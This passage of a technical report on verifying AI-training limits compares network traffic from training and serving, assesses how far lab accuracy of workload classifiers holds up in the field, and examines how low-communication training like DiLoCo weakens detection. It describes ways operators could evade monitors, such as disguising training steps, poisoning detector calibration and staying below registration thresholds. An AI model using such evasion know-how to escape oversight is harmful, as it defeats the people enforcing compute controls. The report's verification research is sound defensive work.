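Requests and answers are tiny compared with gradients. If nacicankaya's estimate for text is scaled down to 64 GPUs, they would send out about 24 MB/s when serving users, less than a thousandth of the 27.6 GB/s in the training example. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), which also measures the contrast on two servers, estimates a much larger ratio for DeepSeek's R1, nearly 100,000 with a 10-second step. It puts one set of gradients at 1.34 TB per step and the text from 72 GPUs at about 1.4 MB/s. But it assumes two bytes per token, and nacicankaya's 250-byte wrapper would reduce the ratio to about 700.

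The gap can disappear if the tap is inside the serving system. Large services often use one group of accelerators to read prompts (prefill) and another to write answers (decode). The prefill group sends the decode group an attention cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in the prompt. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the cache at 70 KB per token for a model similar to DeepSeek-V3.2. A 32,000-token prompt would therefore produce about 2.2 GB, even though its text would fit in a few hundred kilobytes.

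*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculates how much cache traffic a prefill cluster would send out, based on benchmarks with eight GPUs. The results vary widely because newer "hybrid" models replace most of their attention layers with ones whose stored data doesn't keep growing with the prompt:

| System | Accelerators | Total sent | GB/s per accelerator |
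|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, conventional attention | 512 | 3.8 Tb/s | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B, conventional attention | 512 | 2.1 Tb/s | 0.51 |
| Ring-2.5-1T, hybrid | 512 | 170 Gb/s | 0.04 |
| Moonshot's internal model, hybrid | 32 | 13 Gb/s | 0.05 |
| Training example, gradients only | 4,096 | 14.1 Tb/s | 0.43 |

A prefill cluster for either of the first two models would send more per accelerator than the training example. We can therefore expect a serving pod to send out little more than text only if prefill and decode happen in the same pod. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes placing them in different data centers, so shared pods may become less common. The direction of traffic would help an inspector distinguish serving from training, because caches flow mainly from prefill to decode, while pods that share gradients send and receive similar amounts.

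Expert traffic can be as heavy as gradient traffic. In DeepSeek's multi-server units, it crosses 400 Gb/s InfiniBand links, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Xu and colleagues calculate that a GPU processing 512 tokens would exchange about 117 MB per layer if every chosen expert were on another GPU. Over the 58 expert layers of a DeepSeek-V3-style model, this comes to 6.8 GB per pass, which is more than the gradient data an accelerator in the training example sends per step.

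This traffic is also periodic, but its cycle is much shorter. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calculates about 0.24 milliseconds of communication per layer, or roughly 15 milliseconds for all 61 layers. Periodic traffic alone is therefore not enough to identify training. A cycle of several seconds shared by many groups, each large enough to hold a whole model, is much stronger evidence, because serving copies normally work independently.

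Larger racks may make the contrast clearer on the scale-out fabric. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-weight model, on 40 to 56 GPUs inside one 72-GPU rack, where the heavy exchanges can stay on NVLink. Reinforcement learning blurs the contrast because the same run alternates between generating answers and updating weights. Low-communication training weakens the signal by exchanging gradients less often.

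### Which features survive encryption?

The table applies to ordinary encryption without padding, where the operator isn't disguising the traffic. The network-card column refers to the cable between the card and its first switch.

| Feature of training | NVLink | Network card | Between switches | Edge of a pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: gigabytes per accelerator per step | Unknown, since idle filler may look like data | Yes | Yes, if taps cover every route | Yes, as a total for the pod |
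| Period: a burst every few seconds | Unknown, and tensor traffic may drown it out | Yes, with frequent readings | Yes, unless other jobs blur it | Yes, unless other traffic blurs it |
| Symmetry: similar amounts sent and received | Unknown | Yes, though ports may differ | Only after adding up the routes | Yes |
| Number of endpoints: many accelerators acting together | No more than the rack or pod that NVLink joins | Yes, by counting the cards that burst together | Only if addresses stay readable | Number of pods, but not of cards behind a tunnel |
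| Duration: weeks of repeated steps | Unknown | Yes | Yes, if jobs can be told apart | Yes, allowing for interruptions |

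## Can accuracy measured in the laboratory be trusted in treaty monitoring?

A classifier's accuracy in a study describes its performance on one set of traces, which the researchers usually recorded themselves. An inspector needs to know what share of violations the classifier would catch in data centers it was not trained on, and what share of its alarms would be real. Nobody has measured either for encrypted accelerator traffic. Researchers who study website fingerprinting have argued about the gap between laboratory and real-world accuracy for more than a decade, and they have measured how large it can get.

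### How website fingerprinting fared outside the laboratory

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, pointed out that the tests in which attacks on Tor passed 90% accuracy gave the eavesdropper unrealistic help. The eavesdropper and the user had the same browser version and visited the same pages within days of each other, one tab at a time. The team trained a classifier on 100 popular home pages and then changed one condition at a time:

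| Change between training and testing | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loads in another tab | 77% | 10% |
| The user has an older browser version | 76% | 16% |
| The user is in New York, the training machine in Leuven | 67% | 9% |
| The user is in New York, the training machine in Singapore | 76% | 69% |

Distance mattered less than the type of network. The machines in New York and Singapore were in data centers owned by the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. The classifier's accuracy also fell below 50% in less than ten days as web pages changed.

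These tests still used automated browsers. To collect real users' traffic, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, ran an exit relay, the last of Tor's three relays, which can see the site a user visits but not who the user is. Their classifier was more than 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but below 80% with 25 and below 60% with 100. In one test on real traffic, a classifier trained on automated visits had an average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for one trained on real visits.

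Their results also show that average accuracy can mislead. With a larger and less popular set of sites, overall accuracy settled at around 60%, yet the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared. One very popular, easily recognised site raised the average. Similarly, a classifier could score 99% on a data center's pods by recognising the many that serve users, even if it missed the few that train models.

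To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues did not store the traffic, so nobody could repeat their test. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) therefore introduced GTT23, a dataset that other researchers can request. It contains 13.9 million circuits (routes through Tor) from 13 weeks of 2023, with the site names scrambled. About 80% of the 1.1 million sites appear only once, and half of the circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, too little for most web pages. The typical site was 8 times as common in one recent synthetic dataset as in GTT23, and 20 times as common in another. A later study that used GTT23 suggested that an eavesdropper would do much worse than synthetic data had implied, although another study got better results with a different classifier.

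*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) points out that an eavesdropper has to work out where one page visit ends and the next begins. Even GTT23 leaves out this step. The steepest reported drop in accuracy comes from a 2026 paper summarised by Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software. Classifiers in that paper scored 98 to 99% on scripted browsing but below 10% on real people's browsing.

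Shadbeh and colleagues, by contrast, obtained strong results against a background of real Tor traffic. They argue that Cherubin and colleagues put the eavesdropper at an unrealistic disadvantage. Because an exit relay reveals only a site's name, the classifier had to treat all of the site's pages as one, whereas a real eavesdropper could visit the exact pages of interest and train on those. Shadbeh and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, and also found that classifiers that ignore timing are less affected by changes in the network. On this evidence, a classifier can work outside the laboratory if its training examples closely match what it has to find. An inspector would therefore want to know how closely the available examples match the traffic a violation would produce.

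A classifier's accuracy also depends on whether it was trained on traffic recorded at the same point in the network where it is used. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) cites an estimate that training a classifier at one end of Tor and using it at the other cuts its accuracy by 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst. A classifier trained on traffic recorded beside a network card might likewise do badly on traffic recorded between two switches.

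### Leakage between training and test data

A classifier can also score well because its test data is nearly the same as its training data. Suppose a researcher records one hour of a training run, cuts it into 720 five-second windows, and puts a random fifth of them in the test set. Almost every test window then closely resembles a window in the training set, so the classifier may recognise that particular run without learning what training runs have in common.

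Unencrypted header fields cause the same problem in a more extreme form. If packets from one IPsec connection end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can memorise that key index 4711 belongs to an AI training workload. It will score close to 100%, then fail on the next connection, which has a new index. Network addresses, port numbers and Ultra Ethernet's job labels carry the same risk.

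The remedy is to remove the identifiers and keep related recordings on the same side of the split. Two 2026 studies that tried to detect AI training by physical measurements did the second of these carefully:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the GPU's built-in counters, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and never let windows from the same run appear in both sets. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.
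- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and tested the classifier only on AI models that it had not seen. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

How a researcher splits data into training and test sets can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of classifier. Rahman and Tajdari disguised training workloads in various ways. Their final classifier caught every disguise that was in its training data, but when they withheld one of the hardest disguises, it caught that disguise only 43 to 87% of the time.

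### Ten violations in 10,000 pod-weeks

Suppose an inspector monitors 2,000 pods for five weeks, or 10,000 pod-weeks. Two pods secretly train throughout, which makes 10 violating pod-weeks. The classifier detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of compliant pod-weeks:

- real alarms: 99% of 10, or 9.9
- false alarms: 1% of 9,990, or 99.9.

The inspector gets about 110 alarms, and only 9% of them are real. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

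share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Perfect detection would barely change the result. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the share to 50%.

Juarez and colleagues used this formula to criticise earlier work. Their classifier detected 80% of visits to four monitored pages and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of other visits. If the four were among 30,000 equally popular pages, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. But the four were very popular home pages, including Google's and Facebook's. They accounted for 3.5% of visits in browsing logs from paid volunteers, and at that base rate 53% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

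Shadbeh and colleagues reported 95.6% precision at a base rate of 9%. Their figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. At the pod example's base rate of one in a thousand, precision would fall to about 18%. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 306 false alarms in the pod example, alongside 10 real ones, though they measured that rate on 30-second windows. An inspector could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but would then miss more training.

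### When longer observation helps

The inspector in the example could act only on pods that trigger an alarm in at least three of the five weeks. If false alarms are independent from week to week, a compliant pod has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching three. The 1,998 compliant pods would then produce 0.02 false alarms on average, and the inspector would almost certainly catch both violators. However, this rule would delay action by at least three weeks and miss any run that finished within two.

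Now suppose the false alarms have a lasting cause. About 20 compliant pods, or 1%, run a weather simulation whose traffic resembles training, and the classifier flags all of them every week. The weekly false-alarm rate is still 1%, but after five weeks the inspector's list has 20 compliant pods and two violators. Violators make up 9% of the flagged pods, as before, and another year of monitoring would not raise that share.

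*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates how evidence builds up over a day. In their model, power draw dips during each gradient exchange, about once a second. Their detector looks for this rhythm in readings from a power meter outside the operator's control and tracks it as it drifts.

The detector gives each five-minute window a score and multiplies the scores together. A window scores above 1 if fewer than one in four compliant windows would look as suspicious, and below 1 otherwise. A one-in-a-hundred window scores 5. The alarm sounds when the running product passes 1,000, so five such windows in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). If errors in different windows are independent, this rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 0.1%, however long monitoring lasts.

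The disguise that was hardest to detect randomly varied the amount of work in each training step and hid 73% of five-minute windows. With longer observation, the test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. But for 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never have caught them. In a small experiment, training a model to the same quality took 93% more computation with the disguise. All the power traces came from a model of a data center, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated than their simulated ones.

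### When a second signal helps

An inspector could also combine two kinds of evidence, such as traffic and power, and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose the second signal also detects 99% of violations and has a 1% false-alarm rate overall. Requiring both leaves about 9.8 real alarms. The number of false ones depends on how often the second signal repeats the first one's mistakes:

| First signal's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
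|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 16% |
| 100% | 100 | 9% |

Detectors based on traffic and on power could easily make the same errors. Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector picks up a periodic schedule, whatever the cause. They list several compliant workloads that might trigger it, including servers that read prompts under steady load and bulk tests of a finished model. Many of these would presumably produce regular bursts on the network too. A second check would be more useful if its errors had different causes. For example, the inspector could rerun part of the declared work and check whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were busy.

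### Unseen workloads, new hardware and mixed jobs

Data centers change in ways similar to those Juarez and colleagues tested, and the telemetry and power studies give some idea of which changes matter most.

New AI models may be a smaller problem for a classifier than new kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier handled unfamiliar models well. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of it on new recordings from an H200. The version hardened against disguises labelled every window of prefill (prompt reading) as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill, but it missed one training job that shared the GPU with inference. Neither error could be predicted from the 97% score. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure. An inspector would face the same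 uncertainty with any classifier built elsewhere.

The telemetry results for new hardware are encouraging. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. When they trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs was often below 50%, so variety in the training data mattered. Classifiers that use network traffic may transfer less well, because a new hardware generation can move an exchange to another link. For example, a 72-GPU rack can keep expert traffic on NVLink, out of reach of a tap on the fabric.

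Conditions can also drift without any upgrade. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one inference run and used it to check the same model on the same GPU. This check flagged 11% of the rest of that run as abnormal, and 29% of the runs from other days. A reference that covered several days worked much better.

A link between switches can carry traffic from several jobs at once, just as a browser with two tabs open can mix traffic from two websites. Most of the power recordings contain one workload at a time, so they provide little evidence about mixed jobs. Kimpson's recordings of training and inference on a shared GPU are an exception, but they involved a single small model.

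An operator can disguise its training to defeat a classifier, which websites don't do. Rahman and Tajdari simulated this as a contest over five rounds. Before their classifier had seen any disguises, it detected between 6% and 96% of the disguised training in the first round, depending on the disguise. Retraining fixed this each time, but each new round included some disguises that evaded the classifier. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked and ran training only while a copy of it detected nothing suspicious. An inspector should therefore give more weight to the worst result against an unseen disguise than to the average, because the operator will choose the disguise that works best.

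Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. The most effective one mixed a little training into a lot of inference and updated only a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA. Without training on that disguise, the hardened classifier detected it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power as the weights update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

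### Declaring everything that is allowed

Another approach is to use an anomaly detector, which learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the inspector doesn't need to anticipate disguises. Such detectors have a poor record where permitted behaviour is open-ended. Kimpson cites Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper on detecting network intrusions to show that anomalies are hard to spot in these settings. On a company network, for instance, staff keep installing new software, and most of what looks strange is harmless.

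An agreement could require operators to declare every workload, which would make any undeclared workload an anomaly by definition. Kimpson tested this idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from one GPU, where the declared work was inference and idling. A detector developed without examples of model training flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those disguised by any of five methods. In a separate day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but at that rate each GPU would average 19 false alarms a week.

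An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A real data center would have far more than three kinds of declared work, and Kimpson did not test how the method would scale.

### What an inspector has that an eavesdropper lacks

An inspector could require the operator to run declared workloads while the tap records them, and to repeat this after each major software or hardware change. The recordings would be labeled training data, which someone spying on Tor can't ask users to provide. Given how much Cherubin and colleagues gained from genuine training data, this may be the inspector's largest advantage.

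Calibration also gives the operator an opportunity to cheat. Kimpson's detector used 340 windows of declared work to set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to them raised the threshold so far that the detector missed every window of the best-hidden training run. False alarms on declared work did not increase, so they would not have revealed the tampering. A test with obvious training would not have revealed it either, because the detector still flagged over 99% of such training. An inspector would need to witness the calibration and later test the monitor with training hidden about as well as a violator would hide it.

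The inspector also has months of data, while the eavesdropper may have only a few seconds from one page load. A training run that matters for an agreement usually lasts for weeks, so the inspector can set a strict threshold and wait for repeated alarms, as long as the errors don't all have the same cause.

The 9% figure is also less damaging if an alarm leads to a closer look rather than an accusation. In the pod example, the alarms flag 110 of 10,000 pod-weeks. On average, these contain 9.9 of the 10 violations, whereas 110 chosen at random would contain 0.1. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The approach works only if the follow-up requires few resources and exposes little confidential information. A hundred unfounded inspections in five weeks could strain an agreement between rival states.

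### What a credible evaluation would include

No published study comes close to a full test of traffic analysis for this purpose. A credible one would need:

- recordings from the encrypted links themselves, at the planned tap positions, from several clusters and over several months
- test data from workloads, hardware and sites that are absent from the training data, with all identifiers removed
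- compliant work that resembles training, such as prefill, bulk model tests, scientific simulations and any small training runs that the agreement allows
- several jobs on the same links, and routine software updates during the test
- a separate team that knows the classifier and tries to defeat it, with its best result and the cost of achieving it both published
- an alarm threshold fixed before the test, and results given per pod-week at realistic base rates.

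The test would also have to be large. If a test produces no false alarms in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Kimpson's detector raised no alarms during about half an hour of declared text generation on the test day, so its true rate could still be as high as six an hour. For half of the alarms in the pod example to be real, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,000 compliant pod-weeks with no false alarms. Confirming a 99% detection rate would take about 300 staged violations with no misses. Sixty pods could supply the 3,000 pod-weeks in about a year, but weeks from the same pod tend to share the same errors, so a shorter test on many more pods would be better evidence.

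## Does training that communicates rarely remove the volume signal?

The figure of 27.6 GB/s per copy applies when all the copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. In low-communication training, groups of accelerators work alone for many steps between exchanges, which can cut the traffic between groups several hundredfold. At the edge of a pod, this can remove the large difference in volume between training a model and serving one, but the traffic inside each group stays heavy.

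### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. Each group of accelerators has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. One round goes like this:

1. All groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, known as inner steps.
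3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its outer gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model.
4. The groups average their outer gradients, for instance with an all-reduce.
5. The outer update applies this average to the starting weights. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum.
6. Every group receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

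Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two groups finish their inner steps with it at 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. In the simplest version, without momentum, both groups start the next round at 0.92.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million weights, using eight groups and 500 inner steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Increasing the number of inner steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

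### How much the traffic falls

An outer gradient has as many numbers as an ordinary one, so each exchange is as large as before. The groups just make far fewer of them. For N copies, a gradient of size S, H inner steps and t seconds per step:

average rate sent per copy = 2(N − 1)/N × S / (H × t)

In the 70-billion-weight example, each copy sends 276 GB per exchange. With 500 inner steps of 10 seconds, an exchange happens every 83 minutes, and the average falls from 27.6 GB/s to about 55 MB/s. Sending each number with four bits instead of 16 reduces it to about 14 MB/s:

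| Inner steps | Time between exchanges | Average per copy, 16 bits | Average per copy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 10 seconds | 27.6 GB/s | 6.9 GB/s |
| 24 | 4 minutes | 1.15 GB/s | 287 MB/s |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 276 MB/s | 69 MB/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 55 MB/s | 14 MB/s |

nacicankaya estimates that 64 GPUs serving users would send out about 24 MB/s of text. The last figure in the table is lower, so an inspector who looked only at volume could mistake the training group for a chat service. Counting for longer wouldn't help, because both totals grow at a steady rate. Over 30 days, the training group would send about 36 TB and the chat service about 62 TB.

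However, 500 inner steps is at the high end of what developers have used for larger models. Several of the tests described below used between 24 and 100. At 100 steps and four bits, the training group would send about three times as much data as the chat service, compared with the thousandfold difference in ordinary training.

### Streaming DiLoCo and the scaling laws

The original DiLoCo lowers the average rate but not the peak, because each exchange still covers the whole model at once. Sending 276 GB over a 10 Gb/s line would take almost four minutes, and the accelerators would be idle during that time.

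In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) changed DiLoCo in three ways. They exchanged the model in three-layer fragments at different times, let the groups keep training while a fragment was in transit, and cut each exchanged number to four bits. With two groups and 100 inner steps, they trained a billion-weight model on 250 billion tokens. Its loss, another measure of prediction error, was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The groups exchanged 11 TB in total instead of 4,418 TB, and peak traffic was one-eighth of the original DiLoCo's.

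These changes may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried training during the exchange with a model of 1.5 billion weights that was not divided into fragments. The model became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss of quality depends on the size of the model and the number of groups. They used 30 inner steps. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary training, so a positive number means a worse model:

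| Weights | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty is smaller for larger models but grows with the number of groups. Even these small percentages may take a lot of extra computation to make up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from this data that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation.

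Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth between sites a model with 405 billion weights would need for its accelerators to spend 95% of their time computing. Ordinary training needed 324 Gb/s, while DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 13 Gb/s.

### Training between cities and over the internet

Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, doesn't require the groups to keep pace with one another. A central program called the syncer collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends back the result. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared the method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights and found similar quality with eight groups. Four-bit exchanges raised the loss by only 0.09%, but two-bit exchanges raised it by 32%, so there seems to be little left to gain from just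 using fewer bits.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method between real sites, training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s.

Smaller companies have trained larger models over the ordinary internet. The largest published run based on DiLoCo is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The run used 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and its model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Its developers compressed each exchange 146-fold, and the accelerators spent 94.5% of the time computing.

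| Run | Weights | Connection | What each participant holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's public run | 7.5 billion | Internet | Part of the model |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Internet | The full model |
| Google DeepMind's test | 12 billion | Four US regions | The full model |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Internet | The full model |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72.7 billion | Internet | The full model |

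Two other projects have gone past 100 billion weights. 0G says its training framework, DiLoCoX, has scaled to 107 billion with 357 times less communication than an all-reduce at every step. Macrocosmos announced distributed training at the hundred-billion scale in *Orion-100B*. All of these runs are still small compared with frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest ones used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralized models.

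### What a tap would still record

With the original DiLoCo, an inspector could look for large, regular bursts. In the 70-billion-weight example with 500 inner steps, each of the 64 groups would send and receive 276 GB every 83 minutes, at about the same time as the others. A 30-day run would contain about 520 of these exchanges. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 similarly alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronization. The inspector would need many hours of records to notice such a slow cycle, while a few minutes can be enough for ordinary training.

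Streaming flattens these bursts. If the example model had 25 fragments and four-bit exchanges, each group would send 2.8 GB every 200 seconds. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues advise limiting the transfer of a fragment to five steps, which take 50 seconds in this example. Traffic spread over that time would run at about 55 MB/s, then stop for 150 seconds, still averaging 14 MB/s over the full cycle.

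Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, so there is no quiet period between exchanges. The team chose fragments of similar size to reduce the peak bandwidth, but some regular features remain:

- The embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, has its own fragment. It is much larger than the others and goes out once every 24 steps.
- Each group sends the syncer a short progress message at every step, so the length of a step might still be measurable.
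- A group that rejoins after a long failure gets the current state from another group. For the example model, the weights alone would be 140 GB.

Nobody has published a test of whether an inspector could pick these out of a data center's other encrypted traffic.

Inside a group, training proceeds as usual. If the example's 64 copies formed eight groups of eight, each copy would still send 245 GB to the others in its group every 10 seconds. A tap beside the network cards would record this traffic as easily as before.

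The volume signal is harder to observe when a group fits inside one rack. A single copy in the example uses 64 accelerators, and a Vera Rubin rack has 72, so all the heavy traffic could stay on NVLink, which is hard to tap. The scale-out fabric would carry little besides the outer gradients. Low-communication training therefore weakens the evidence most where racks are large, and the industry is moving toward larger racks.

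### Each group usually needs the whole model

In most of these methods, every group needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, identify this as a remaining constraint on decentralized training. Macrocosmos points out that the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200 GPUs, at about $50 an hour.

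This requirement is a serious obstacle for volunteers but a modest one for a company with modern racks. The Streaming DiLoCo paper counts 12 bytes of memory per weight for ordinary training, plus another 8 for DiLoCo's outer update, most of which can sit in the CPU's memory. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 TB of GPU memory, so it could hold a model with 1 to 1.7 trillion weights, depending on how much of the outer update's data is kept in CPU memory. That is before allowing for gradients and intermediate results, and it is too little for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

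Pipeline methods avoid the limit by splitting one copy of the model across several sites. The intermediate results must cross the slow link, so developers compress them heavily. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis compressed this data up to 100-fold. Pluralis trained its 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world.

Larger models are easier to split between sites in one respect. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data sent between sites for each token but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time to send the data. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combined pipelines with infrequent exchanges between copies of the model and found only a modest loss of quality, but its largest model had a billion weights.

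Pipeline traffic would look different from DiLoCo's to an inspector, because data would flow between the same sites throughout every step, with no long gaps between exchanges.

### Rahman's simulation of training below the thresholds

Some proposed AI rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computation, and require operators to register large clusters so that inspectors can find those runs. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used simulations to test whether a well-funded developer could exceed the training limits using only clusters too small to register. Each site, or node, had at most the computing power of 16 H100 GPUs, the registration threshold in one proposed international agreement. The nodes were connected at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s), less than the average US home download speed, and the training run could last about two years.

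The simulator multiplies several estimates of lost efficiency. One is for rare exchanges:

efficiency = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05. Fifty inner steps would reduce effective computation by about 8.5%, and 500 would reduce it by 13.5%. In most of the simulated runs, the number of groups mattered much more than the number of inner steps. Overall efficiency fell from 80% with two nodes to 15% with 625.

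A second adjustment allows for memory. Small nodes can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than would be ideal. The fourth column below shows how much well-planned, centralized training would produce a model of the same quality:

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Weights | Equivalent centralized training (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in the proposed agreement) | 2 | 91 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
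| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act threshold) | 34 | 160 billion | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 250 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 180 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The first two rows are the most worrying for a regulator. A few dozen small sites could reach 10²⁵ operations for about $31 million, roughly three times the cost at a single site. Reaching 10²⁶ operations costs more than 120 times as much.

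Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier. The table offers weaker support for this, because the $3.8 billion run is only as good as 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of centralized training, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh on developers who deliberately train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, but this run uses 51 times the ideal amount of data for its model.

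Rahman also extrapolated the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it a robust finding that small sites can cross the thresholds, but considers the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations.

In the simulation, a developer can also partly make up for low bandwidth with more hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ operations costs $13 million at 1 Gb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. A very slow link would therefore be an obstacle, though Rahman doubts that governments could keep developers from buying faster internet connections.

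Rahman is also pessimistic about detecting these runs from internet traffic. A node can help reach 10²⁵ operations while using less than 40 Mb/s (5 MB/s), which is below the roughly 6 MB/s that 16 GPUs serving text would send, based on nacicankaya's figures. Rahman therefore puts more trust in tracking chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters and encouraging whistleblowers.

This pessimism applies to finding hidden sites among millions of internet customers. An inspector at a declared data center already knows where the accelerators are and may have taps inside it. Rahman's result provides little evidence about whether those taps could reveal the heavy traffic within each group.

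### How far could this training scale?

Epoch AI is also optimistic about the technology but doubts that independent developers can gather enough chips. It found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030. Judging from the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that today's decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

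Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run, whereas Rahman's model gives a similar penalty at only 625 nodes. Neither figure comes from a test at a comparable scale.

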